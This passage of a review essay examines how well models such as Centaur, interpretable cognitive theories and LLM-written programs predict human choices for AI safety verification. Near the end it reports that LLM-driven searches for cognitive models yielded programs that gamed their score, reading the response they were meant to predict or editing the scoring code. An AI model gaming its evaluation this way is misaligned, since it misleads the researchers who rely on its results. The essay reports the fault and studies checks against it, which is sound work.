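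The same eight models scored between 0.788 and 1.033 nats on eighteen experiments from a newer collection, Psych-201, none of which they had trained on. This spread is almost nine times as wide as before. The two test sets contain different tasks with different numbers of options, so the drop from about 0.6 to 0.4 when the scores are converted to probabilities does not show that accuracy fell. In three of the new experiments, people also give numbers on a scale, such as the probability of an electric shock, and even a good model has to spread its probability over many possible answers.

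The rescaled scores allow a fairer comparison, although the tasks still differ. They leave out experiments without a clear score for guessing.

| Model | Familiar experiments, new people | New experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3 14B, fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Centaur (70B) | 0.46 | 0.46 |
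| Qwen3 14B, not fine-tuned | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Cognitive models | 0.30 | not available |

Larger models have little advantage in the middle column, but on new experiments the smallest models lost much of their accuracy and Centaur lost none. This ranking depends on the measure, though. On the unscaled average over all eighteen experiments, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats Centaur, 0.79 nats to 0.82 (lower is better), largely because of one task about electric shocks.

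Fine-tuning sometimes made predictions worse. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of a word's ink and ignore the colour that the word spells. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave people's responses an average probability of 0.76 before fine-tuning and 0.53 afterwards. Across all eighteen experiments, only three of the fourteen fine-tuned models beat the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that had never been trained on Psych-101.

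Oh and Gobet had no cognitive models to compare with theirs on these experiments, so their results can't show whether interpretable models would have held up better. They trust their models to estimate the noise ceiling only for the kinds of experiment in Psych-101.

### Do the models use the task or only the pattern of choices?

Each transcript contains the person's earlier choices, and people often repeat their choices. A network could therefore score well by continuing a pattern of button presses while ignoring what the person saw. In 2025 Xie and Zhu argued that Centaur may have learned a shortcut of this kind, and Liu and Ding questioned whether it understands instructions. Each pair tested Centaur on four experiments. According to Oh and Gobet's summary, Centaur kept most of its accuracy when the critics cut the transcript down to the choices or removed the instructions.

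Overall accuracy can't settle the matter, a difficulty for which Oh and Gobet cite Bowers and colleagues. A model that uses the task and a model that uses the pattern could get the same score. (Whether accurate prediction would count as an explanation of behaviour is a separate dispute.)

Oh and Gobet tested the shortcut theory by removing information in steps. In one experiment, for example, a transcript says that the participant saw a small white triangle, pressed R and learned that R was correct. They first deleted the instructions. They then replaced the details of what people saw and were told with generic words such as "a shape", keeping the sentence structure and the choices. Finally, they left only the choices and a minimal statement of the options. At each step they measured how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

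$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

If a model scores 0.45 nats on a two-option task with the full transcript and 0.57 with a reduced one, $R$ is about 0.5, so about half of its advantage over guessing remains. A negative $R$ means the model does worse than guessing.

| What the transcript still contains | Average R, 27 experiments |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
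| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and sentence structure, with stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

Masking the stimuli and feedback accounts for 75.7% of the total loss between the first row and the last. The abstract describes this as destroying 75.7% of learned information, but the table shows that nothing useful remained. The pattern held for all eight models.

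This is strong evidence that the models depend on what people saw and were told, but weaker evidence about how well choices alone could predict behaviour. The models had never trained on masked transcripts, and a network can fail on unfamiliar text even when the text contains useful information. The below-chance scores suggest that something like this happened. Training a new model on masked transcripts would better show how much information the choices contain.

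Oh and Gobet also partly confirmed the critics' results. They found that choices alone predict well on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, though not on average across tasks. Like Liu and Ding, they found that removing the instructions reduces accuracy only slightly. In a familiar experiment, the stimuli may be enough to identify the task. But a designer who wants to know how pedestrians would respond to a new rule needs a model whose predictions change when the instructions do.

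Oh and Gobet also tested whether a model treats the order of trials as meaningful when it isn't, a concern they link to Namazova and colleagues. They shuffled the earlier trials 50 times for each prediction. Shuffling hardly changed the predictions in an experiment where people pick the odd one out of three unrelated objects, where order should not matter. It did change them in an experiment where people choose between money now and money later. Order carries information in that experiment because the experimenters based each offer on the person's previous answer.

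In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) question how much Centaur's special training contributes. They described the spaceship planning task to other language models without training them on it. These models fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some comparisons the difference was not statistically significant. This result covers only one much-studied task, but it suggests that a general language model may already contain some of what Centaur needs to predict people's choices.

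### From the laboratory to ordinary life

Reading computer code is closer to everyday work than choosing between slot machines. In *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026) tested Centaur on nine published studies in which people worked out what a piece of code would print, rated how readable it was or looked for errors. Centaur's predictions were closer to people's answers than Llama's. They also depended less on a participant's earlier answers and improved more with information about the task, which counts against the shortcut theory. The comparison with Llama doesn't show how close Centaur came to the noise ceiling, or whether a simple readable model would have done as well.

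Other groups have trained language models on less artificial data. According to Oh and Gobet, a model called Socrates learned from 2.9 million responses by about 400,000 participants in social-science survey experiments. HumanLLM learned from posts on Reddit, Twitter and Blogger and from Amazon data. Be.FM learned from economic games, personality questionnaires and research papers.

Training on broader data did not produce models that could predict behaviour everywhere. On 46 tasks from Psych-101, Be.FM scored 0.99 nats on average, slightly worse than the 0.92 of a Llama model of the same size without fine-tuning. The smaller version of Socrates scored 15, meaning it gave people's responses an average probability of about one in three million. A score that bad is probably due more to unfamiliar answer formats than to a poor understanding of human nature. It would still be disastrous in a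 world model, because a verifier would treat the model's probabilities as correct.

A model of a particular person, often called a *digital twin*, needs records of that person in many different situations. Oh and Gobet point out that Psych-101 and Psych-201 don't follow anyone from one experiment to another, so researchers can't use them to learn whether someone who takes risks with gambles also takes risks elsewhere. Psych-101 also contains little about participants' age, personality or income, and Binz and colleagues acknowledge a strong bias towards people from Western, educated and wealthy societies.

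The larger gap is that nobody in the experiments with published scores takes back a steering wheel, doubles a dose of medicine or silences an alarm. Each Psych-101 transcript covers a single session, so it can't show a nurse who stops checking a program's recommendations after a month in which they were all correct. The transcripts also leave out anything the experimenter couldn't put into words, such as a glance or change of pace before someone steps off a kerb.

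Some of the tests are related to a safety problem but don't cover it. The additional experiments that Binz and colleagues used include the Moral Machine, which asks people whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. It records people's opinions about cars rather than how they behave in front of them. Psych-101 also includes a go/no-go task, in which people must press a button at one signal and hold back at another, as a pedestrian must at a red light. But Oh and Gobet note that the transcripts mark only the button presses as responses. Centaur gets a perfect score because there is only one possible response to predict.

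The collections are also too small to test predictions of rare behaviour. Centaur's main test used 992,867 responses, so if people did something dangerous once in ten million choices, the test would have about a 10% chance of containing even one example.

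## How much accuracy do interpretable models give up?

Centaur's lead over the cognitive models is a poor measure of the accuracy lost by making a model interpretable, because only Centaur could adapt to each person. A fair comparison gives an interpretable model and an uninterpretable one the same information about the same choices. Researchers have come close to this in studies of gambles and simple games.

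Comparisons of existing models can show whether interpretable models predict worse today, but not whether they always must, because someone may build a more accurate interpretable model later. Showing that they must would require an argument about every interpretable model anyone could build.

### Completeness

A theory's error means little until one knows how much of it any model could have avoided. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a measure they call *completeness*, the share of the achievable improvement over a naive baseline that a theory captures:

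$$\text{completeness} = \frac{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{theory}}}{E_{\text{naive}} - E_{\text{best}}}$$

Here $E_{\text{naive}}$ is the error of a crude rule such as guessing at random, and $E_{\text{best}}$ is the lowest error any model could reach with the same information. Suppose the naive error is 0.40, the theory's is 0.28 and the best achievable is 0.25. The theory removes 0.12 of the 0.15 that a model could remove, so it is 80% complete. The other 0.25 of the naive error is noise, which does not lower the theory's completeness.

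Fudenberg and colleagues used a lookup table to estimate the best achievable error. The table stores the average of what people did in each distinct situation and predicts that average for the next person. A table for the crossing needs only six averages, one for each combination of three car distances and two signal colours. A table would not work for video, because no two clips are identical. In such cases researchers often use a neural network's error instead. That error may be higher than the best achievable one, which would make every theory's completeness look too high.

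Readable theories vary widely on this measure. Fudenberg and colleagues found that cumulative prospect theory, a formula for how people value gambles, was 95% complete at predicting the sure sum people consider equal in value to a gamble. Among the models they tested of how people imitate a random process, such as a run of coin tosses, the best was only 24% complete.

A model can also have a high completeness score while leaving out important facts, because the score measures only how well it uses the facts that were recorded. Suppose researchers at the crossing start recording whether pedestrians are on their phones, and the best achievable error falls from 0.25 to 0.15. A model that ignores phones still has an error of 0.28, but its completeness drops from 80% to 48%.

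The score also assumes that somebody has fitted the theory to the data. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that completeness rates only a theory's best-fitting version. It proposes an alternative that accounts for all the parameter values that are plausible under the theory, so a theory scores lower if many of those values fit badly. The alternative better reflects the situation of a designer who takes parameters from a published study and has no footage of her own street.

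### Choices between gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected people's choices on 9,831 problems, each offering two gambles. They ordered kinds of theory by how much can affect a choice under each, and used neural networks to search for the best theory of each kind.

Expected utility theory is the most restrictive model in the table below. It assumes that a person values each payoff according to a curve, so a second $100 may add less value than the first, and weights that value by the payoff's true probability. Prospect theory adds a second curve for probabilities, because people may treat a small chance as if it were larger. A neural network was used to fit the shape of both curves, but the theories are still readable because each curve can be plotted. The least restrictive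 model is an unconstrained neural network, which takes in all the numbers in both gambles and can combine them in any way.

| Model | Problems on which it favoured the majority's choice | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, learned curve | 81.41% | 90% |
| Prospect theory, learned curves | 82.33% | 93% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% | 98% |
| Unconstrained network | 84.81% | 100% by definition |

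(The last column is a calculation from the middle one, with a coin toss as the baseline and the unconstrained network as the ceiling.)

Accuracy rose each time the researchers relaxed a constraint. The largest gain came when they let the value of one gamble depend on what the other offered. Several of the 21 other published theories they tested allow for some dependence of this kind, but none of the 21 did better than prospect theory on these problems.

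The *mixture of theories* was the most accurate of the readable models. For each problem, it blends two payoff curves, one of which gives losses extra weight, and two probability curves, one of which exaggerates small chances. If every payoff in one gamble beats every payoff in the other, it ignores the curves and predicts that people will choose the worse gamble at a fixed rate. On squared error, the researchers' main measure, it did at least as well as the unconstrained network, and it needed less data.

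However, two neural networks decide how to blend the curves, so an auditor can read all four curves but not the rule that chooses among them. Peterson and colleagues found that the choice of payoff curve depends mostly on the largest payoff, the smallest payoff and the spread, but this only summarises the network's behaviour and does not replace the network. The fully readable theories in the table reach at most 93%.

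### Choices that depend on other people

Unlike choosing between gambles, some decisions require people to predict what someone else will do. When a pedestrian and a driver are each waiting to see whether the other will give way, each has to guess the other's next move. Economists call such a situation a game. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, recorded 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games. In each game, two players each chose between two options, and a grid showed the payoffs for every combination of choices. Nobody played the same game twice or learned how a game had turned out before the session ended.

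The classical theory, Nash equilibrium, was 22% complete. It assumes that each player has correct beliefs about the other and responds to them perfectly. A theory with more realistic players was 82% complete. These players dislike risk, assume that the opponent chooses at random, and sometimes pick the worse option. Their mistakes follow the same formula as those of the noisily rational pedestrian. A version in which players think one step further ahead, and may misjudge how error-prone the opponent is, reached 86%.

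All of these theories use the same parameters for every game. When Zhu and colleagues let neural networks set the parameters separately for each game, completeness rose to 96% or 97%, depending on how many parameters the networks set. Much of the improvement came from letting the rate of mistakes vary, since people choose less reliably when a game is hard to work out. As with the gambles, 100% completeness is the accuracy of the researchers' own unconstrained network.

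In both studies, readable theories with fixed parameters captured roughly 82% to 93% of the achievable improvement, and a network inside a readable formula recovered most of the rest. A designer can limit that network's effect on predictions. In the kerb example, suppose a network sets β, the reliability of the pedestrian's choices, from video of the scene, and the designer restricts β to values between 1 and 3. With the utilities used earlier (2 for waiting, 1 for crossing), the probability of crossing then always lies between 0.05 and 0.27. An auditor can dispute those limits without understanding the network. The mixture of theories is limited in a similar way, because a blend of two curves always lies between them.

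These completeness figures barely measure how well the models predict rare events. Both groups fitted their models by squared error, which is even less sensitive than log-likelihood to mistakes about small probabilities. Two models could both be 97% complete and still differ tenfold in the probability they give to the event a safety proof depends on.

### The gap depends on the amount of data

Few safety engineers will have data on people's choices in thousands of different situations. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a contest with much less data. Entrants used 210 problems to build models of how people choose between gambles, and the organisers tested the models on 60 new problems. Twenty teams submitted a model by the deadline.

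The organisers converted each model's error into roughly the number of people one would have to watch face a problem before their average choice predicted the next person better than the model does. The winning entry, which scored 23.7, gave a machine-learning algorithm the predictions of a behavioural theory called BEAST, along with features built from the theory's parts. In BEAST, a person combines an estimate of each gamble's average payoff with several kinds of mental simulation of how it might turn out.

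The best entry without any machine learning, which was largely based on BEAST, came second with 22.7. The difference was not statistically significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth, with 15.2.

Plonsky and colleagues also compared BEAST with older theories on problems where people received no feedback. BEAST had a mean squared error of 0.0100, compared with 0.0198 for the best version of prospect theory. Adding machine learning to BEAST reduced its error only to 0.0092. For a designer with this amount of data, choosing the wrong readable theory would have added about twelve times as much error as leaving out machine learning.

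Peterson and colleagues found that BEAST fell behind their unconstrained network once the network had enough problems to learn from. They suggest that small datasets may have kept psychological theories simple, and that theories will have to become more complex to capture the patterns in larger datasets. One response is to combine theory with machine learning. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues introduce such a hybrid, BEAST-GB, in *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, the later journal version of the contest paper.

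### The argument that the trade-off is a myth

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that there is often no real trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. She reasons that, for a given dataset, many models usually predict almost as well as the best one, and if these models are varied enough, at least one of them is likely to be simple.

Many different models can be almost equally accurate, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a table describes 1,000 pedestrians by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the signal is red and whether the person is on a phone. A rule predicts "cross" or "wait" for each of the 1,024 possible combinations. If 500 of the combinations occur only once in the table, reversing the prediction for any one of them changes the rule's accuracy on those records by 0.1 percentage points. Reversing ten of those predictions in the most accurate rule therefore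 lowers its accuracy by at most one percentage point, and there are more than $10^{20}$ ways to choose the ten.

Nearly all of those rules are as complicated as the original. By this argument, a simple and accurate rule is likely but not guaranteed, and the argument is strongest where noise hides the finer patterns.

The gambling contest is a good example. Fourteen entries did not predict significantly worse than the winner, and one of them used no machine learning. *ElementaryNet* (d'Eon, Murad and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example by examining GameNet, a leading model of how people play games, which combines steps of strategic reasoning with a neural network. The network was supposed to represent people who do not think about what their opponent will do. But d'Eon and colleagues proved that it could compute a reply to an opponent's likely move, so that description was wrong.

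They then built a network that can't represent this kind of reasoning. For each outcome of a game, it first merges the two players' payoffs into a single number, which discards the information a player would need to predict the opponent and respond. On 26,553 observations from 366 games, the restricted model predicted as well as GameNet, to within statistical error. The constraint gave one part of the model a definite meaning, but the part that turns the merged numbers into choices is still a black box.

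GameNet is also a warning to auditors against relying on labels alone. A component labelled "has seen the car" may be responding to something else, so the auditor needs a proof or an experiment to rule that out.

Another difficulty is that equally accurate models may imply different reasons for the same behaviour. The restricted network predicted equally well whether d'Eon and colleagues built it to represent one step of strategic reasoning or up to three. An auditor therefore can't use accuracy on these games to determine how many steps people reason through. That could matter at a crossing, where one pedestrian steps out because the road looks clear and another because she expects the driver to brake.

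Rudin's argument works best for tables of meaningful features, which somebody has to choose. This is easy for gambles, because payoffs and probabilities describe the problem completely, but there is no such list for a street. Whether a pedestrian is on her phone is a useful feature, but a camera records pixels. In practice a neural network would have to recognise the phone, so the interpretable rule would depend on a model that people can't interpret.

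*Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) studies gambles described in words. One of its methods uses the theory BEAST to label 20,000 numerical gambles, trains models on them, and then trains those models on choices between the verbal gambles. Here too, the theory helps train the predictor, but the result isn't a formula an auditor can read.

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their work on games. Outside the laboratory, the outcomes, the opponent's intentions and even the available strategies can be unclear, so a grid of payoffs may leave out much of what people respond to.

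### The argument from size

Another reason to doubt that readable models can always catch up is that what people do often depends on what they know. A patient may double a dose because the tablets look smaller than her old ones, because her sister takes two, or because she confuses milligrams with micrograms. A model that predicts which patients will do this must contain the knowledge that leads them to it, or an equivalent. Even if each item of that knowledge were written as a plain sentence, the model could be too large for anyone to read.

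Suppose the relevant knowledge consisted of a million short rules. An auditor who checked one a minute for eight hours a day would need more than 2,000 working days. She would also have to consider how the rules combine, and a million rules form about 500 billion pairs.

Even in the study of gambles, researchers have found so many departures from expected utility that a single model can hardly capture them all, according to *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions* (2019). Across psychology, Oh and Gobet note that each new kind of experiment typically requires new model components, and that models from different areas use formalisms that are hard to reconcile. Using a separate readable model for each situation also requires a way to decide which model applies.

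A predictive model can be much smaller than one that copies how a creature works, because it needs only the knowledge that affects the outcome in the safety specification. For example, a model of whether drivers take back the wheel in time can leave out their views on politics. Da Pelo and colleagues cite older writers who took the copying approach to its limit. Rosenblueth and Wiener remarked that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat", and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thought that a model subject to every possible constraint would reproduce a whole human being.

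A designer can also leave knowledge out and accept vaguer predictions. Suppose 5% of pedestrians haven't noticed the car and cross 95% of the time, while the rest have noticed it and cross 1% of the time. A model that distinguishes the two groups scores 0.06 nats, where lower is better, while one that gives everyone the same probability of 0.057 scores 0.22. The second model is much less accurate, but its probability is correct on average. A car that relied on it would slow down for everybody, so the missing knowledge would make trips slower but wouldn't cause more collisions, as long as the mix of pedestrians stayed the same.

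The argument from size is therefore a serious objection to sharp predictions of open-ended behaviour, but a weak one where a specification concerns a narrow action and a few features carry most of the information. Even in the open-ended case it isn't a proof, because engineers audit large systems by dividing them into parts that interact in only a few places, and nobody has shown that human knowledge can't be divided similarly. Some methods keep the readable part small by storing the knowledge elsewhere. ROTE's programs for predicting a pedestrian can be a few lines long partly because the language model that writes them already contains a lot of knowledge about streets. According to Oh and Gobet, a language model has also written readable cognitive models that matched or beat Centaur, using a method called GeCCo. In both methods, the auditor reads the program but not the knowledge the language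 model used to write it.

### Predicting without explaining

Some cognitive scientists argue that a model can predict behaviour well without explaining it. In *Not Even Wrong* (2025), Orr, Cranford and colleagues make this case against Centaur, which they describe as a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition. Their main complaint is that Centaur offers no mechanism, meaning an account of the memories, goals or calculations that produce a choice.

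Orr and colleagues support their argument with examples of what a theory of the mind rules out. No serious theory of memory allows people to recall long lists of words better than short ones, or to remember an event better just because time has passed. According to Orr and colleagues, Centaur could learn either pattern if the data contained it, because it can fit almost any statistical regularity. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020), an economics paper, proposes a way to measure this difference. It scores a theory on its restrictiveness, or how much conceivable behaviour it excludes, as well as on its completeness.

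Orr and colleagues also point out that Centaur has 7,000 parameters for every choice in its training data. This overstates the problem, since fine-tuning trained only about ten per choice, and Centaur was accurate on people who were not in its training data. Their more important point for safety is that Centaur does not specify how long mental processes take, such as holding back a response. Whether a driver takes over before a crash depends on that timing.

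Oh and Gobet, who build models of the same type, accept that these models explain nothing about how a person chooses. Da Pelo and colleagues add that many mechanisms can produce the same outputs, so even a perfect match with people's choices would not reveal which mechanism people use.

Whether this matters to a safety auditor depends on what she has to check. Suppose a hospital wants to know how often nurses will override a warning, and it has records of 50,000 recent warnings from the same wards and software. The auditor can count the overrides and compare them with the model's predictions. An explanation of the predictions would help, but she doesn't need one as long as conditions stay the same.

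She needs an explanation if the event is too rare to count, because a probability calculated from more common events is only as good as the account of how those events combine. She also needs one when the designer proposes a change, such as sounding a horn, because past choices alone don't reveal whether people stepped out through inattention or impatience. (The AI system may itself change the conditions under which people choose.)

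Some specifications refer directly to a state of mind. For example, a program might be required not to leave a patient with a false belief about her dose. Checking this rule requires a model with a variable for what she believes. A model that predicts only whether she takes one tablet or two can't show that the program meets the rule, however accurate it is, because she could take the right number of tablets and still have a false belief about her dose.

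An explanation helps in these cases only if it is correct, and the auditor can test it because she can read it. She can check separately whether people on phones look up less often, or whether a horn makes them stop.

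## Can a readable model be extracted from an accurate one?

Even if a safety engineer keeps an accurate black-box model out of the world model, she can use it to find the cases that a readable model gets wrong. She can then correct the readable model and give the verifier only the corrected version. Psychologists have a procedure for this, and some researchers now automate parts of it with language models.

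### Scientific regret minimisation

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, named the procedure *scientific regret minimisation*. Regret, in their sense, is error on a case that was predictable. The steps are:

1. Collect a large number of choices and train a neural network on them, with no psychological theory built in.
2. Fit a simple readable model to the same choices.
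3. List the cases where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what those cases have in common and add that factor to the readable model.
5. Refit the readable model, and repeat until the two models predict about equally well.

Researchers compare the readable model with the network rather than directly with the data because, in a large dataset, many of the cases where the model disagrees most with the data are flukes. Suppose the true rate of crossing is 30% in each of 1,000 situations, and researchers film 20 pedestrians in each. By chance alone, about five of the situations will show 12 or more people crossing. A model that correctly predicts 30% everywhere will look worst in those five, and anyone who studies them will be looking for a pattern in noise. A network trained on all 20,000 pedestrians is less likely to reproduce the flukes.

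Agrawal and colleagues work out when the network is the better guide. Let $f$ be the true rate in a situation, $g$ the readable model's prediction, $\hat f$ the network's prediction, and $y$ the rate in the data, which differs from $f$ by noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Then, on average over situations,

$$E[(y-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + \sigma^2$$

$$E[(\hat f-g)^2] = E[(f-g)^2] + E[(\hat f-f)^2] + 2E[(f-g)(\hat f-f)]$$

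Both lines contain the readable model's true error, $E[(f-g)^2]$, which the researcher wants to measure. Comparing the model with the data adds the noise to this error, while comparing it with the network adds the network's own error and a term that depends on whether the two models err in the same direction. The network becomes the better comparison once these two terms total less than the noise, which takes a lot of data. In practice this point is hard to identify, so Agrawal and colleagues waited until the network predicted better than the readable model.

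They tried the method on about 15 million judgements from the Moral Machine, the survey about whom a self-driving car should spare. In each dilemma, an empty car will kill one of two groups of pedestrians, and the participant decides whether it stays in its lane or swerves. The readable model gave each type of character, such as a girl, a doctor or a dog, a value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty if a group was crossing illegally and another if the car had to swerve to save that group. The formula for the noisily rational pedestrian then turned the two totals into a probability. This model had 22 weights, compared with more than 3,000 in the network.

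The readable model disagreed most with the data on a dilemma where 99.4% of 649 participants had apparently chosen to kill four people instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11% and 26% of participants made that choice. A gap this large is very unlikely to arise by chance in a sample of that size, so a fault in the data seems likely.

The disagreements with the network were more useful. In the largest ones, a person crossing illegally was in the car's path, and an animal was crossing legally in the other lane. For one such dilemma, the readable model predicted that 70% of participants would let the person die. The network predicted 27%, and the actual figure was 30%. The readable model was wrong because the sum of its two penalties outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that people come before animals,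 along with five other contrasts, such as old versus young. They then repeated the procedure three times.

| Model | Judgements predicted correctly, on new dilemmas |
|---|---|
| Readable model at the start | 75.6% |
| Round 1: six contrasts between groups | 76.0% |
| Round 2: further contrasts, such as doctors versus others | 76.4% |
| Round 3: combinations of two factors | 76.4% |
| Round 4: combinations of three factors | 76.8% |
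| Neural network | 76.8% |

The readable model already had 96% of the network's advantage over a coin toss. Recovering the rest made the model almost ten times longer, with 211 weights. Agrawal and colleagues call the result entirely interpretable, and every weight has a plain label, but an auditor can't interpret each weight on its own. For example, in dilemmas between people and animals, the model gives people who cross legally a weight of −0.65. This probably offsets part of a general weight of about 1.1 for crossing legally, because the signal matters less when the alternative is to save a dog. Read alone, though, it looks as if participants penalised people for obeying the signal.

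The researchers also tested three of the discovered factors in new experiments, after registering their predictions. One factor was that participants protect criminals less than other people. When the car was heading for a person crossing legally, 65% of participants saved a criminal over a dog, while 88% saved a homeless man over a dog. Another was that participants excuse children for crossing illegally, unless an adult is with them. Ten of the twelve predictions about this factor were correct.

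In this study a person carried out step 4. Agrawal and colleagues regard that as a safeguard, because a person can reject a factor that makes no psychological sense. They cite a network that learned hospital-specific details from medical images instead of the diagnosis. A purely statistical search was also less successful. It started with 1,562 features, including combinations of two and three factors, and kept 181, but the resulting model predicted only 75.8% of judgements correctly. The contrasts the researchers had spotted, such as people versus animals, each depend on about twenty types of character at once.

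Kuperwajs and colleagues also applied this procedure to the game four-in-a-row. According to Oh and Gobet, the trained network exposed systematic failures in a readable model of how players search ahead, failures that were not apparent from the raw data alone.

### Centaur as the reference model

Few studies have enough participants to train their own network. Binz and colleagues therefore used Centaur as the reference for an experiment with fewer than 100 people. Participants judged which of two fictitious products was better, after seeing whether each of four experts had approved or rejected each product. They knew how reliable each expert was. When an expert approved only one of the two products, that product was the better one 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of the time, depending on the expert.

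Binz and colleagues first asked a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to explain the participants' choices. One explanation was that people choose the product with more approvals and, if there is a tie, follow the best expert. The researchers turned this into a formula and scored it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each fitted parameter. The formula scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5 (lower is better).

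Binz and colleagues then looked at the ten choices on which Centaur had the largest advantage. In these, the participants had chosen the product that a better expert had approved, even though it had fewer approvals. So they replaced the either-or rule with a weighted average of two rules, counting approvals and following the best expert. The new model scored 71.7.

Suppose, for example, that only the best expert approves product A, and only the two weakest approve product B. Counting approvals gives A one point and B two. The other rule gives the experts weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, so A gets 1 and B gets 0.375. A participant who averages the two rules, with more than about 62% of the weight on the second, will tend to choose A. An auditor can follow this calculation on paper, but could not follow one that uses Centaur's 70 billion parameters.

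*Automated scientific minimization of regret* (Binz, Rmus and colleagues, 2025) automated the whole loop for the same experiment. It started from three textbook rules: follow the best expert who distinguishes the products, count approvals, or weight each approval by the expert's reliability. In each round, a script selected every choice that Centaur predicted better than the readable model by at least 0.05 nats of log-likelihood. A language model, Qwen3-32B, then received those choices and the readable model's code, and rewrote the code.

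After five rounds, the average AIC over thirty runs was 80.7, and the best program scored 71.7. The fit improved for every participant. Extra weight on the most reliable expert kept appearing as a factor, in an amount that varied from person to person, which is close to what the researchers had found by hand. Results varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 17, so a designer would need to run the search many times.

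The noise ceiling that these programs reach, according to the abstract, is Centaur's own score, which need not be the best possible. The comparison is also weaker than a test on new data, because the researchers fitted each readable model to a participant's choices and computed its AIC on those same choices. The AIC's penalty corrects for fitted parameters, but not for a search guided by the same errors it is meant to remove. This probably makes little difference for a two-parameter formula, but it could matter for a longer program, which a designer would want to freeze and then test on people whose data were not used in the search.

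### Programs written by a language model

Regret minimisation repairs an existing model, but researchers can also have a language model write many candidate models and keep the ones that fit best. Rmus, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) took this approach with GeCCo in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models using Large Language Models*. They gave a language model the task's instructions, participants' data and a template, and asked it to propose cognitive models as code. They tried GeCCo with three language models, on data from tasks of decision-making, learning, planning and working memory, and report that the programs rivalled or beat the best models in the literature.

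*Discovering symbolic cognitive models from human and animal behavior* (Castro and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model in a related way. According to *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026), the language model repeatedly alters programs, and the search favours those that assign the highest probability to the recorded behaviour. Kwon and colleagues' method, DisCo, works similarly but adds two checks. A validator rejects programs that break basic rules, and a cleaner looks for parameters that are redundant or barely differ between people, then prompts the language model to simplify the program so that it no longer needs them.

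DisCo was tested on three tasks, with 386 to 1,358 participants in each. In the learning task, people repeatedly choose among three options. One option pays off 80% of the time and the others 20%, and every 15 trials a different option becomes the good one. The standard model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad outcomes. DisCo's best program has a single learning rate but includes forgetting, so an option's value fades while a person isn't choosing it. For example, an option worth 0.6 that loses a fifth of its value on each trial is worth about 0.2 after five trials.

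This rule predicts that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they should be to switch to it when it becomes the good one. Researchers can check this separately. The rule was also more accurate than the standard model. On people who had played no part in the search, DisCo's programs had an average Bayesian information criterion (BIC) of 70.6 when the search started from a minimal model and a worse 74.5 when it started from the standard model, compared with 76.1 for the standard model itself. (The BIC resembles the AIC but usually penalises parameters more heavily.) In the planning task, however, starting from an established model worked much better than starting from almost nothing, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model that researchers supply.

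The most important result for a safety engineer came from switching off both of DisCo's checks. On the planning task, when the search started from the simpler standard model, this lowered the programs' score from 221 to 158. Kwon and colleagues think faulty programs produced the lower score, which would otherwise indicate a better model. A program can score well without predicting anything if it reads the participant's actual choice before calculating the probability of that choice. Among the programs the search accepted without the checks, 2.5% did this and 17.8% gave different answers when run twice on the same input.

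An automated search for a high score will exploit such faults whenever it can. The validator tests for one of them by corrupting later data and checking whether earlier predictions change. A test like this can show that a program doesn't exploit the fault, but not that its account of human psychology is correct.

Kwon and colleagues also ran GeCCo five times on each of their three tasks. In every task, only three of the five final programs were valid. Some of the invalid programs used the response they were meant to predict, and others contained errors such as probabilities that did not add up to one. This was possible because GeCCo lets the language model edit the code that computes the score. All 15 of DisCo's programs were valid. Kwon and colleagues developed DisCo and chose the definition of validity, so an independent test would be more convincing, although the faults they found in GeCCo's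 programs are clear errors.

An auditor also needs to know whether a parameter is labelled correctly. Kwon and colleagues checked this by comparing parameters with facts about the participants. In the planning task, the parameter for how much people plan ahead was lower in older participants and higher in those with higher IQ scores, as earlier research had found. The correlations were only about 0.1 to 0.2 in size, so they support the label but don't prove it is correct.

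### Small networks and opened networks

A network can be easier to understand if its designers keep it small. A *recurrent network* has a memory made up of numbers that it carries from one trial to the next. If there are only two numbers, researchers can plot the memory as a point on a graph and see how each outcome moves it. Kwon and colleagues cite Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) for networks with very few units, and Miller and colleagues (2023) for limiting how much information can flow through a network. This limit encourages each number in memory to represent a separate thing. Kwon and colleagues object that the designer fixes the architecture in advance in such methods, which limits what new mechanisms the methods can find.

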